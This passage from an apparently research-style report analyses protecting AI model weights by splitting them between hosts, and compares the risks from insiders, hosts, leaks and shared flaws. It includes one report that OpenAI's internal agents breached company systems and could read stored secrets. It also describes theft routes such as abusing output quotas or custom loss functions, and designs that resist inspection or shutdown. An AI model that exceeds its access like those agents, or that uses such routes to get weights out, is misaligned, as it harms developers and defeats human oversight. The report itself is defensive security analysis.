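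The benefit depends on the hosts' TEEs not failing together. Buying one from Intel and the other from AMD would help against a software flaw like the one in *Mior*, which could otherwise compromise both hosts at once. Thiergart and colleagues use the same reasoning when they require two network encryptors from different suppliers on every link between buildings. Using different vendors would help less against interposers, since both TEE.fail and DDRop work on Intel and AMD machines. A thief would still have to install an interposer in each host's building, so it matters more that different companies guard the two buildings.

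## Whether an owner can give up its plaintext copies

Sealed dealers and training on shares protect the weights from the owner's staff only if the owner keeps no readable copy. But developers keep using the weights long after the main training run, and nearly all of this work needs a machine that can read them. Much less of the work requires staff to have that access, so an owner could remove most of its staff's access without changing what its machines do.

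The table shows whether each main job could run on shares or behind a narrow interface, a few approved programs that use the weights without letting anyone copy them.

| Job | Must a machine read the weights? | Behind a narrow interface? | On shares? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving checkpoints | Only to resume training | Yes | Yes, for storage |
| Fine-tuning | Yes, at present | Yes, for planned methods | So far only for small models |
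| Reinforcement learning | Yes, at present | Yes, if all the machines are inside | Far too slow |
| Quantization (rounding the weights to save space) | Yes, at present | Yes | In principle |
| Evaluation | Yes, at present | Yes, for tests that use only prompts and answers | Yes, but slowly |
| Interpretability research | Yes | Partly | Only for analyses planned in advance |
| Backup | No | Yes | Yes, for storage |

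### Checkpoints

A model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight. A checkpoint from which training can resume is much larger. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) counts 14 bytes per weight: two for the weight itself, and twelve for a more precise copy of it and the two running averages that the Adam training method keeps. The checkpoint is therefore 14 terabytes and contains every weight twice. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) explains that a developer needs the extra twelve bytes, called the optimizer state, to restart training properly. A thief who only wants to run the model needs just the 2 terabytes of weights.

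Developers save checkpoints often because large training runs keep breaking down. Han and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 3, whose training was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. According to *BitSnap* (2025), developers typically save every few hundred training steps. The copies add up even in small projects. In *LLMTailor* (2025), Sun, Huang and colleagues trained an eight-billion-weight model further on medical text, saved it every 100 steps and ended up with 1.8 terabytes of checkpoints, or about 16 complete copies. Sixteen checkpoints of the trillion-weight model would take 224 terabytes.

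An owner that wants to give up its plaintext has to find and destroy every copy. Storage systems never need to read these copies, so the training program could encrypt each checkpoint before it leaves the cluster and decrypt it only after a crash. The usual practice is more convenient for developers, but it also makes a stolen checkpoint easier to use. As Sun and colleagues describe it, each GPU saves its own piece of the optimizer state, but the weights typically go into a single file so that the model is ready to run at any time.

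### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

For fine-tuning, RAND suggests giving trusted researchers two functions in place of the weights. The first takes an input already converted to numbers and returns the final layer's output. The second takes the gradients at the final layer and works backward through the network to return the gradients at the input. Researchers can use these functions to train components that sit before or after the model. Changes to the model's own weights would have to happen behind this interface.

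Such functions are easy to get wrong. RAND points out that an engineer could steal all the weights by repeatedly calling a function that returns one at a time. Letting engineers choose any loss function is also dangerous, because one could define the "loss" as the value of a particular weight, read it off, and do the same for every other weight.

Fine-tuning can also run on shares, as Xie and colleagues showed with their adapter, but only at a small scale so far.

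Reinforcement learning is harder to move onto shares. The model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Developers often run the attempts and the training on separate groups of machines, so the training machines have to send the new weights to the others after each update. In *FlashNext-RL* (2026), a study of training a Qwen language model this way, the trainer sent about 260 gigabytes of weights to six inference engines after every step, and each transfer took 15 to 18 seconds. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar system in which every inference replica holds the full weights. *When Shards Fly* (2026) covers systems in which both groups of machines stop work until every engine has the complete new weights.

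No person has to see the weights during training, so all of it could run inside a sealed network. Training on shares would be far too slow. Xie and colleagues' fine-tuning setup processed about nine tokens a second with a small model. At that speed, one attempt of 10,000 tokens would take more than 18 minutes, and reinforcement learning needs very many attempts. The owner could train on plaintext and generate only the attempts on shares, but the trainer would then have to act as a dealer and split the whole model again after every step.

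### Quantization

Before release, developers often quantize a model, which means rounding its weights so that each takes up less space. A single approved program can do this without showing anyone the weights. Quantizing secret-shared weights is possible in principle, but rounding the shares causes the same errors as dividing them by ten.

Quantization also makes the model easier to steal. At four bits per weight, the trillion-weight model shrinks from 2 terabytes to 500 gigabytes. RAND notes that four-bit models still perform decently and advises owners to assume that a thief will take only four bits of each weight, even if the owner runs the model at full precision.

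### Evaluation, interpretability and backup

Most evaluations send the model prompts and grade its answers, so they can run through the same text interface that customers use. Tests that retrain the model, for example to see what it can do without its safeguards, need the same access as fine-tuning.

Interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally, is the hardest job to do without plaintext. Researchers look at whatever seems interesting and then write new code to investigate it further. RAND says popular interpretability and debugging software gives users full access to the weights. RAND's third security level, which is meant to stop insiders and criminal groups, doesn't allow that access.

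RAND offers two ways to keep such research going. Researchers could work freely in a room with no network connection and no electronic devices going in or out, or they could run any code they like on a server that limits how much data comes out. One of RAND's examples gives each researcher a gigabyte a month, with at most 50 accounts. A single researcher would need nearly 42 years to take the 500-gigabyte version of the trillion-weight model, but a thief who controlled all 50 accounts would need only ten months. Together, the accounts could take out 600 gigabytes a year. RAND suggests a yearly total of 1% of the model's size, and 600 gigabytes is 30 times that. The owner of a model this size would have to set much smaller quotas.

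Backups are the easiest copies to give up, because nobody computes with them. The owner could encrypt them and split the key, or store the weights as shares in different places. But backups are easy to overlook. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention insecure backups in their design paper only to exclude them from its scope.

### Refreshing the shares

Suppose an owner does destroy every readable copy and leaves the model as shares at two hosts for years. The shares would still need regular refreshing, so that a thief can't combine ones stolen at different times, but this doesn't take a dealer. In proactive secret sharing, an idea that Rafail Ostrovsky and Moti Yung put forward in 1991, the hosts refresh the shares themselves. Starting from 82 and 55, with arithmetic modulo 100, it works like this:

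1. Host A draws a random number, 20, subtracts it from its share and sends it to Host B, which adds it. The shares are now 62 and 75.
2. Host B draws 30, subtracts it from its share and sends it to Host A, which adds it. The shares are now 92 and 45.
3. Both hosts delete their old shares and the random numbers.

The new shares add up to 137, which is still 37. Both hosts draw a random number, so a thief who can predict only one host's numbers still can't predict the change.

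| What the thief has | Sum modulo 100 | Does the thief get the weight? |
|---|---|---|
| Host A's old share and Host B's new one (82 and 45) | 27 | No |
| Both old shares (82 and 55) | 37 | Yes |
| Both new shares (92 and 45) | 37 | Yes |
| The owner's copy (37) | | Yes |

The hosts have to delete old shares from their backups too, or a thief could collect an old pair later.

For the trillion-weight model, each host would have to send 8 terabytes of 64-bit random numbers to the other. Each could instead send a short seed from which both hosts generate the same numbers, if they are willing to rely on a pseudorandom generator.

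Hosts can also replace a lost share without the owner's help if the threshold is lower than the number of hosts. With Shamir's line 37 + 20x, the hosts hold 57, 77 and 97, modulo 101. If Host 3 loses its share, the other two can recover it as twice Host 2's share minus Host 1's, which is 2 × 77 − 57 = 97. To keep their own shares secret, Hosts 1 and 2 first agree on a random number, say 10. Host 2 sends 2 × 77 − 10, which is 43 modulo 101, and Host 1 sends 10 − 57, which is 54. Host 3 adds them to get 97 and learns nothing else. So the owner doesn't need to keep a plaintext copy in case one host fails.

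Refreshing the shares does not affect any plaintext copies the owner keeps, and it cannot undo a theft. A stolen model keeps working, unlike a stolen signing key, which a company can replace and tell everyone to reject.

### Keeping a few guarded copies

An owner that can't give up its plaintext can still reduce the number of copies, as RAND recommends from its second security level onward. At the second level, researchers may copy the weights to other servers, as long as the owner checks that each copy meets the rules. At the third, the weights are in a few centrally managed locations, perhaps one each for training, research and production, and staff can't make another copy without approval from several people, including a senior executive.

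RAND would also limit how many people have each kind of access:

- 100 people may run their own code on the weights with limited output.
- 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network.
- 20 may make copies.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about these numbers. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought this reduction unnecessary, unrealistic or unjustified. They also disagreed about output limits, which some considered extremely useful and others considered ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. RAND replies that better interfaces make restricting access less painful, since people who can do their jobs without copying the weights don't need permission to copy them.

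The draft standard from Thiergart and colleagues takes this approach much further with its Weight Enclaves, where even interpretability research would have to happen. An owner can have several enclaves in separate buildings but can't connect them by network. Hardware limits how fast data can leave each one, so that stealing a whole model would take too long even if nobody noticed. Data too large to send under that limit has to leave on encrypted drives. The draft doesn't set the limit, and it says these rules might make training a model across several sites impossible.

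RAND's fourth level gives 5% of the model's size per year as an example of such a limit. For the 2-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 3 kilobytes a second. If the model sent out plain text, everyone using that site would have to share about 500 words a second. That might be enough for a company's own research, but not for a popular chatbot. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving bandwidth by removing the model's written reasoning before its answers leave the enclave. They also accept that their limit works only if the model is much larger than the output its users need.

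RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes guarded buildings just for running finished models. They would use data diodes, hardware links that carry data in only one direction. RAND considered its fifth security level out of reach in 2024, but now says developers could build these centers with proven technology. The centers would run fixed software and limit connections and physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

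### Whether enclaves and split hosts can work together

Enclaves and split models seem to have opposite requirements. An enclave lets out as little data as possible, while hosts that compute on shares exchange enormous amounts. Xie and colleagues' small fine-tuning run generated 3.9 terabytes of traffic per server. That run would use up 39 years' allowance under a limit of 100 gigabytes a year, so two enclaves can't act as the two hosts.

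The owner could instead train, test and study the model inside an enclave, split it there and send out only the shares. The hosts could be ordinary data centers. At 64 bits per weight, each share of the trillion-weight model would be 8 terabytes, far too much for the enclave's network connection, so the shares would have to leave on encrypted drives. The drives for Host A and Host B should travel separately and use different keys, since anyone who could decrypt both would have the model.

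In this arrangement, the enclave protects the weights from the owner's staff, and the split protects them from the hosts. The owner still has plaintext, but only in a building where few people can access it. Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing their two-person rule with "cryptographic split-knowledge mechanisms", so that neither person has the whole key. An owner might therefore use secret sharing to protect a key inside the enclave even if it never splits the model itself.

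This plan is more realistic than destroying the plaintext. Most new versions of a model start from an old one, so an owner that destroyed its last readable copy could improve the model only by computing on shares, which is far too slow, or by working inside sealed hardware. Destroying the plaintext makes more sense for a model the owner no longer plans to change.

### Models that nobody can inspect

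There is also a safety argument for keeping a readable copy. Long and colleagues acknowledge that their own design, in which blocks constantly change, prevents anyone from inspecting or disabling the weights. In their view, this rules out safety evaluations and content controls, and could help people run harmful AI services without fear of a takedown.

Anyone who can send prompts can still test how the model behaves, so the point about evaluations is too broad. But researchers would lose the tests that look inside the model, such as probes. A probe is a simple detector trained to find a pattern in the model's internal values, such as one that appears when the model is lying. In Long and colleagues' design, the values passing between blocks are scrambled by random matrices that change every 30 seconds, so a probe that worked on those values would fail a minute later.

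Switching off such a model could be even harder than inspecting it. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) describes an earlier version of the idea, in which people who contribute computing power receive credentials to use the model. The credentials have value only while the system runs, so the people who could shut it down would lose money by doing so. Long and colleagues suggest that a diverse group of participants monitor the model, enforce rules on its use and publish continuous measurements for outsiders to check. That would help people notice a problem, but enough participants would still have to agree to stop the model.

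Using two named hosts with additive shares solves the shutdown problem, because either host can stop the model by refusing to compute, and a regulator or court would know whom to order. The hosts could also run an evaluator's probe on the shares and reveal only the result, although they would have to agree on each test and it would take much longer. But if the owner has destroyed its own copy, either host can permanently destroy the model by deleting its share, deliberately or by mistake. Adding a third host and setting a threshold of two would prevent that, but then it would take two hosts to stop the model.

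## What thefts, leaks and failed key-splitting schemes show

Most owners will keep at least one readable copy of their weights, which splitting does not protect. Splitting may be worth the heavy computation it requires if thieves mostly steal weights from outside hosts, but if they mostly steal them from owners, the money would be better spent on the owners' own security.

A limited search of cases up to December 2026 found no confirmed insider theft of the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). In the closest cases, employees took other secrets or allegedly tried to. Weights have leaked, but apparently through outsiders who had been given complete copies by the developer. In the most instructive failure of a split secret, one cloud account controlled every share of a cryptocurrency company's keys.

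### Insiders at OpenAI and Google

In October 2026, federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room at the company's San Francisco offices. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found the recorder on September 30, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a television. OpenAI determined that it had been there for about two days. The engineer was not authorized to enter the room, where executives often discussed unreleased research and product plans.

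*FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) describes the FBI's affidavit. About six weeks before staff found a recording device, the engineer allegedly asked an internal OpenAI assistant which rooms held six or more people and where important meetings took place. A hidden camera later filmed him checking behind the television. OpenAI couldn't recover or decrypt any files from its copy of the device's memory card, so it is still unknown whether the device recorded a conversation.

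The engineer has pleaded not guilty. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) reports that his trial will start on January 20, 2027, and that he faces up to five years in prison on one count of secretly recording conversations. Prosecutors haven't charged him with espionage. In filings covered by ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026), they say that a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit him to an AI venture, and that the FBI arrested him days before he was due to leave for Saudi Arabia. They haven't said what he wanted the recordings for. His lawyers say he booked the trip for paternity leave more than two weeks before the alleged installation.

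OpenAI said it had "no indications of this individual inappropriately accessing or exfiltrating model weights", according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026). The word "inappropriately" leaves open whether the employee's job gave him legitimate access. Even a conviction wouldn't show that he could have stolen a model, because a microphone can't copy model weights. At most, a recording might have helped someone plan a theft, for instance by revealing who has access to the weights or when the next release is due.

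The internal assistant is a more direct concern for an owner that splits its weights. If it reveals where executives meet, it might also reveal where the export job stores its checkpoints, unless the owner has restricted its answers. Such questions may look like ordinary work, and an employee can ask them without breaking into anything.

The other case has already gone to trial. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than two thousand pages of confidential documents to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. During that time, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. The department's list of what he stole covers Google's AI chips, its network hardware and the software that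 joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, but it doesn't include model weights.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts but upheld the others. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Ding received a sentence of one year in prison minus one day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). He is appealing. In October, the US State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned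 over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Ding started copying documents about a year and a half before Google caught him. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that the company locked him out of its network in late 2023, after learning that he had publicly pitched his startup to investors in China. Prosecutors said he had also asked a former intern to swipe his badge at Google's offices while Ding was in China. Yet Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge describing the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Since even this theft went unnoticed for so long, a more careful thief might never have been caught.

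Stealing weights would probably have been harder. Ding's lawyers said that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents he took. An owner can restrict weights to far fewer people, and RAND suggests letting only 50 work with them directly. Weights are also much larger. At 100 kilobytes a page, Ding's two thousand pages would come to 200 megabytes, while a trillion-weight model takes up 2 terabytes, ten thousand times as much. RAND's level-four example for such a model is an output limit of 100 gigabytes a year. Under that limit, a thief would need 20 years to take the whole model, but Ding's documents would have used only 0.2% of one year's allowance.

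Splitting the weights wouldn't have helped Google against Ding, because he stole its supercomputer designs. A rival with those designs could try to build a similar supercomputer and train its own model on it. An owner worried about competitors therefore has to protect much more than the model.

AI agents with internal access now also count as possible insiders. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own agents breached its internal systems in 2026 and could read 956 stored secrets.

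### Models that leaked from outside recipients

In 2023, Meta planned to release its LLaMA language model gradually to researchers and partners, but the model leaked on 4chan, an anonymous message board, a week after the announcement. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish recount the episode in an opinion piece about securing AI research and mention speculation that the leak was intentional, to avoid accountability. Nobody could take the model back, and the leak led to a wave of work on open language models.

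The other leak, in January 2024, was of a model with 70 billion weights from Mistral, a French AI company. Volkov and colleagues write that reporting points to a few companies that Mistral had given the full model to develop applications. An employee of one of them apparently leaked it. A model of that size takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. At four bits per weight, it takes up 35 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick.

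On these accounts, the thief didn't need to break into the developer or a data center. The developer had handed over plaintext weights, and someone who received them, or had access to a recipient's copy, passed them on. This is the danger of extra copies that Shamir described for keys. Even recipients who are nearly all honest can add up to a large risk. If each of 300 recipients had a 1% chance of leaking the model, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would leak it is

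1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

With three recipients, it is about 3%.

These leaks support the basic reason for splitting weights, which is that other organizations shouldn't hold complete copies. But simpler measures could also have prevented that. Mistral's partners wanted to build applications, and they could have done much of that by sending prompts to a model on Mistral's own machines. Splitting the weights between two hosts would also have kept the partners from copying them, but it would have made the model enormously slower. LLaMA's researchers wanted to run and modify the model themselves. A single share would have been useless to them, so splitting would have meant giving them a slow service instead of a model.

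Volkov and colleagues expect companies to respond to such leaks by giving outsiders only a text interface. They consider this too strict for auditors, because tests limited to prompts and answers tend to be shallow and interpretability research is nearly impossible without gradients. RAND's suggested functions, which return gradients but no weights, would solve part of this problem. Volkov and colleagues propose guarded rooms for auditors, much like the isolated room RAND suggests for interpretability research. A milder version would give auditors locked-down laptops that connect only to the company's research system and have no USB ports or printer output. An auditor could still photograph the screen or memorize its contents, but couldn't copy billions of weights that way.

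They don't estimate whether this would reduce auditors' productivity by a fifth or by nine-tenths. Still, an auditor in a guarded room can work on plaintext at full speed, and no method of computing on shares comes close to that.

Neither leak is good evidence about large hosts. The researchers and application developers who received these models were supposed to use them, often on their own machines, and may have had little security. A cloud company that runs a model for its owner has professional guards, access logs and a contract it wants to keep. The theft that Habryka described in his exchange with Anthropic, in which a cloud company's executives order a raid on a customer's weights, would be quite different from either leak. Meta had also already decided to share LLaMA widely, so recipients may have seen less harm in passing it on than in leaking a secret commercial model.

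### How one account undid Multichain's split keys

Multichain ran a bridge, a service for moving cryptocurrency from one blockchain to another. Users deposited tokens on one blockchain and received matching tokens on the other, so the bridge held large sums. Its servers held shares of the keys to that money and used MPC to sign transfers together, so no server needed a whole key. In theory, a thief would have had to break into several servers.

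In practice, the servers all ran under the personal cloud account of Multichain's chief executive, Zhaojun. Blockworks' *Multichain* relays the team's account of what happened next. On May 21, 2023, Chinese police detained him and confiscated his computers, phones, hardware wallets and recovery phrases (lists of words that can restore a cryptocurrency wallet). The team lost access to the servers. His family appears to have later logged into the cloud account using information from his home computer, and gave the engineers limited access to fix technical problems.

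On July 7, someone began making unauthorized withdrawals from the bridge, which came to more than $130 million. Zhaojun's sister then found a login from an IP address in the city of Kunming and a series of transfers from the addresses that the MPC servers controlled. She moved the remaining user assets elsewhere and told the team, and the police detained her as well. Multichain shut down and had to ask the domain registrar for help because it couldn't take its own website offline.

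The events Blockworks describes don't establish who made the withdrawals, though its article opens by naming Zhaojun and his sister as responsible. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, suspected an inside job. The way Multichain set up its servers caused this uncertainty. The police had Zhaojun's devices, his family had found a way into his account, and anyone else with the right login could have got in too. If a separate organization had run each server, investigators could at least have asked which of them had approved the transfers.

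None of this required a flaw in the cryptography. A higher threshold or more servers wouldn't have helped, because the same account would have controlled the extra servers too. Splitting a key is also meant to keep it usable when something goes wrong, such as the loss of a server, but Multichain couldn't keep operating without one person's login.

This strongly supports the objection that an owner who administers every host gains little by splitting. If separate organizations had run Multichain's servers, as Dauterman and colleagues recommend, a stolen login would have given a thief control of only one.

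The Multichain case provides much less evidence about the dealer. Once one account controlled all the servers, it made no difference whether a dealer had split the keys or the servers had generated them jointly. So the case doesn't show how often a thief would target a splitting job or an owner's backup.

The comparison between signing keys and model weights is also imperfect, first because they differ in size. A typical key is 32 bytes long, and a thief who controls the servers can take the money with one signed transfer, without copying the key. A thief with access to both hosts of a trillion-weight model would have to bring the shares together. Moving Host B's 8 terabytes to Host A would take nearly 18 hours at one gigabit per second. The thief could then add the shares, round the result to four bits per weight and send out 500 gigabytes in a little over an hour.

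Those 19 hours give the owner a chance to notice, which Multichain's users never had. But traffic in the first 18 hours might not stand out, because hosts that compute on shares already exchange huge amounts of data. The owner would do better to watch and limit traffic from the two hosts to anywhere else.

A model owner also has to split the weights again for every new version, whereas a company can use one signing key for years. With monthly releases, the plaintext weights would pass through the export and splitting jobs twelve times a year, and an attacker who missed one release could wait for the next. Multichain's failure may therefore understate the risk on the owner's side. It may also overstate the danger in another respect, because a thief can spend stolen cryptocurrency at once, while a stolen model is worth little without expensive machines to run it or a buyer who has them.

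### What stays out of the public record

These few cases aren't a fair sample of thefts. They became public because someone made a mistake, published the stolen material or took something whose absence was obvious.

| Case | How it came to light | Could someone more careful have avoided this? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI recorder | Staff found it behind a television | Probably, with a better hiding place |
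| Linwei Ding | Google learned of his public pitch to investors | Yes, by pitching in private |
| LLaMA | The weights appeared on 4chan | Yes, by keeping the copy private |
| Mistral's model | The leaked model became public | Yes, by keeping the copy private |
| Multichain | The money left addresses that anyone could watch | No |

A thief who copies weights leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing. People who leak a model for fun or on principle want others to have it, so their leaks nearly always come to light. A spy or a competitor would keep the copy secret. The public cases therefore tend to overrepresent careless recipients and underrepresent professional thieves, who would be an owner's most likely reason to split a model.

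No host appears in the table. Data centers may have kept the weights safe, or a theft from one may have stayed secret. When an employer suspects an employee and calls the FBI, the case can end in a public trial. But a host that discovered a break-in would have reason to tell the customer privately, and both companies might prefer to keep it secret. If the host's own executives had ordered the theft, as in Habryka's scenario, they would be best placed to report it but would have the most reason not to.

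The absence of a confirmed insider theft of weights is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose five developers have each had weights worth stealing for four years, which makes 20 developer-years without a known theft. If the true chance of a theft were 14% a year at each developer, a clean record would still occur about one time in twenty:

0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05.

By the usual statistical standard, such a record rules out only risks above about 14% a year, assuming every theft becomes known. If only half do, the risk could be as high as about 28% a year.

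For hosts, the same calculation gives an even looser limit. Three cloud companies over four years make 12 host-years, and a clean record rules out only risks above about 22% a year. If only one theft in four came to light, the limit would rise to 88%. An owner can't tell from these numbers whether its hosts or its staff are safer. It would learn more by hiring people to attempt a theft from each side and seeing how far they get.

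## How much risk splitting removes when the owner can be compromised

Splitting the weights doesn't stop a thief who gets in through the owner, such as an insider, but it does stop one who can steal from only one host. How much splitting reduces the risk depends on how likely each kind of theft is, and nobody has good figures for that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The percentages and prices used here are therefore illustrative.

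### Adding up the ways to steal a model

Let q be the yearly chance that someone steals the weights through the owner, and h the yearly chance that someone steals whatever a given host holds, which is the same for both hosts. Assume for now that the three thefts are independent.

If both hosts hold full copies, the weights are safe only if the owner and both hosts all escape theft. The yearly risk is

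1 − (1 − q)(1 − h)².

If each host holds one additive share, a thief among the hosts has to rob both, which has a chance of h². The risk becomes

1 − (1 − q)(1 − h²).

| Example | q | h | Risk with full copies | Risk with a split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful owner, risky hosts | 2% | 5% | 11.6% | 2.2% |
| Leaky owner, safe hosts | 10% | 1% | 11.8% | 10.0% |
| Leaky owner, risky hosts | 10% | 5% | 18.8% | 10.2% |

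The careful owner with risky hosts and the leaky owner with safe hosts start with almost the same risk. Splitting removes four-fifths of it for the careful owner and less than a sixth for the leaky one. It can't reduce either owner's risk below q, which would remain even if no host were ever robbed. Adding a third host and requiring all three shares would lower the careful owner's risk only from 2.2% to 2.0%.

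It's tempting to conclude that a leaky owner shouldn't bother, but the last row suggests otherwise. The reduction in risk is

(1 − q) × 2h(1 − h),

which is the chance that the owner escapes theft and a thief robs exactly one host. This hardly depends on q. With risky hosts, splitting removes 9.3 percentage points for the careful owner and about 8.6 for the leaky one. The leaky owner with safe hosts gains little mainly because its hosts were already safe.

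An owner that could run its model at a single host should compare the split with one full copy, not two. The risk with one copy is 6.9% for the careful owner with risky hosts and 10.9% for the leaky owner with safe ones, so splitting removes less risk than it does against two. The formula assumes that the hosts refresh their shares every year. If h is 5%, the chance of losing both shares within five years is 1.2% with yearly refreshing and 5.1% without any.

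### When the split makes the owner less safe

Running a model on shares takes extra engineers and systems, for example to maintain the computation software, deliver the shares and supply random numbers. Some of them may be able to reach the plaintext weights or both hosts, which raises q. If q rises from 10% to 12% for the leaky owner with safe hosts, the total becomes

1 − 0.88 × 0.9999 ≈ 12.0%.

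That is slightly worse than the 11.8% it faced without a split. If 50 people accounted equally for the original 10%, adding only about eleven more like them would raise it to 12%.

In general, splitting reduces the risk only if it raises q by less than

2h(1 − q) / (1 + h),

or roughly twice h. The leaky owner with safe hosts can afford a rise of only 1.8 points. The careful owner with risky hosts can afford 9.3, so its q could go from 2% to 11.3% before the split did any harm.

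After the September 11 attacks, the political scientist Scott Sagan similarly warned in *Problem of Redundancy Problem* that extra guards can make a nuclear plant less secure, partly because any of them might be working with the attackers. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that a larger force also makes it easier to require two people for every critical task. An owner that hires more engineers could likewise have them check one another, in which case q might not rise at all.

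Bunn also showed how much such arguments depend on invented numbers. In one of Sagan's models, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points because people leave the work to others. With six guards, effectiveness falls to zero. If each addition instead multiplies every guard's effectiveness by 0.85, it never reaches zero. Bunn found no public data showing which assumption is closer to the truth. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a generic security system as guards were added, and the results supported two of Sagan's three explanations for why redundancy backfires.

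One of the three is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel protected. The harm to a split model depends heavily on which precautions the owner relaxes. If the careful owner stopped checking its hosts, h could rise from 5% to 31% at each host before the split lost its whole advantage. If the owner relaxed the controls on its own staff, each percentage point added to q would add nearly a point to the total risk.

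### A thief who takes the cheapest route

The formulas don't account for a thief with a budget, who can compare the owner with the hosts and choose the easier target, because they treat thefts like accidents that strike each organization at a certain rate. *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025) describes the usual way to calculate what such an attack costs. If any one of several routes is enough, the attack costs as much as the cheapest route. If the attacker has to complete several steps, it costs the sum of those steps.

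With full copies, a thief can steal the weights by compromising the owner or either host, whichever is easiest. With a split, the thief must compromise either the owner or both hosts.

| Price of robbing the owner | Price of robbing each host | Cheapest theft with full copies | Cheapest theft with a split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 10 | 15 | 10 | 10 |

If compromising a host costs a thief 4, splitting the weights doubles the cost of stealing them, from 4 to 8. Requiring a third share would raise the cost of compromising enough hosts to 12, but the thief would then rob the owner for 10. If each host costs 15, splitting doesn't help, because the owner is already the cheapest target. That owner should spend the money on its own security. If it raised the cost of compromising itself from 10 to 20, stealing a full copy from a host would cost 15. A split would help only then, by raising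 the cost of theft to 20.

A thief who can't afford to rob both hosts gives up in the probability model but tries the owner instead in the price model. A determined spy agency would probably try the owner, while an opportunist who works at one host might well give up. Thieves who switch to the owner raise q, so they count toward the limit on how far q can rise. For the careful owner with risky hosts, splitting still reduces risk unless these thieves and the extra staff together push q above 11.3%.

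The cost of stealing the weights also depends on the thief. An engineer who can already open the owner's checkpoints spends almost nothing, whether or not the owner splits the model. An employee at Host A might spend 1 to steal a full copy there, but would have to spend another 4 to get Host B's share if the owner split the model. RAND warns that cost estimates are especially misleading for states, which develop attack tools once and use them many times. A state that already has a way into the hosts' software might get both shares at little cost.

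Adding the prices of robbing the two hosts also overstates the total if one purchase can be used against both. Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg give the example of an intruder who has to pass a turnstile and then an office door. Distracting the guard at the turnstile costs $30 and following an employee through the door costs $80, for a total of $110. A forged badge that works at both costs $100. Suppose that robbing a host costs 4, of which 3 pays for a software exploit that works at either host. Robbing both then costs 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, so the split raises the price only from 4 to 5.

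### Flaws that open both hosts

Reliability engineers call this common-cause failure. According to *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), a study of digital control systems in nuclear plants, such a failure requires a cause and a coupling factor that lets the cause reach several components. For a split model, the cause might be a stolen password, and the coupling factor might be a login that works at both hosts.

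A flaw in a shared provisioning pipeline has the same effect as a theft from the owner, because a single break-in gives the thief the whole model. Its probability therefore belongs with q, even if the thief copies the shares from the hosts' machines. If it were included in h instead, squaring h would reduce it to almost nothing.

Engineers often describe the overlap with a beta factor, the share of a component's failures that hit all the redundant components at once. The table applies a beta factor to the case of the careful owner with risky hosts, keeping each host's total risk at 5%.

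| Share of host thefts that open both hosts | Risk with full copies | Risk with a split |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.6% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 11.1% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 9.3% | 4.5% |
| 100% | 6.9% | 6.9% |

The risk with full copies falls because more of the thefts now happen together. At 100%, the two hosts are effectively one target, so splitting does not reduce the risk.

*Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) models systems in which one shock can disable several randomly chosen components at once. A thief who needs two shares will instead look for something the hosts have in common, so a beta factor borrowed from machinery would probably be too low for hosts.

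Separately run pipelines would remove many of these connections, but Dauterman and colleagues think complete separation is very hard with today's systems. Liu and colleagues point out, for example, that two hosts in the same cloud data center still share its staff.

An owner can look for such connections before it tries to quantify them. Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, propose listing the smallest groups that could cause a protected action, counting components under common control as one. The list has to include people who can update, repair or recover the system. In a protocol from the authors' company, Havenlon, the ordinary route requires five independently controlled parts of the system, but a route that involves replacing a certificate requires only three. An owner that counted only the ordinary route would overestimate how many parts a thief has to control.

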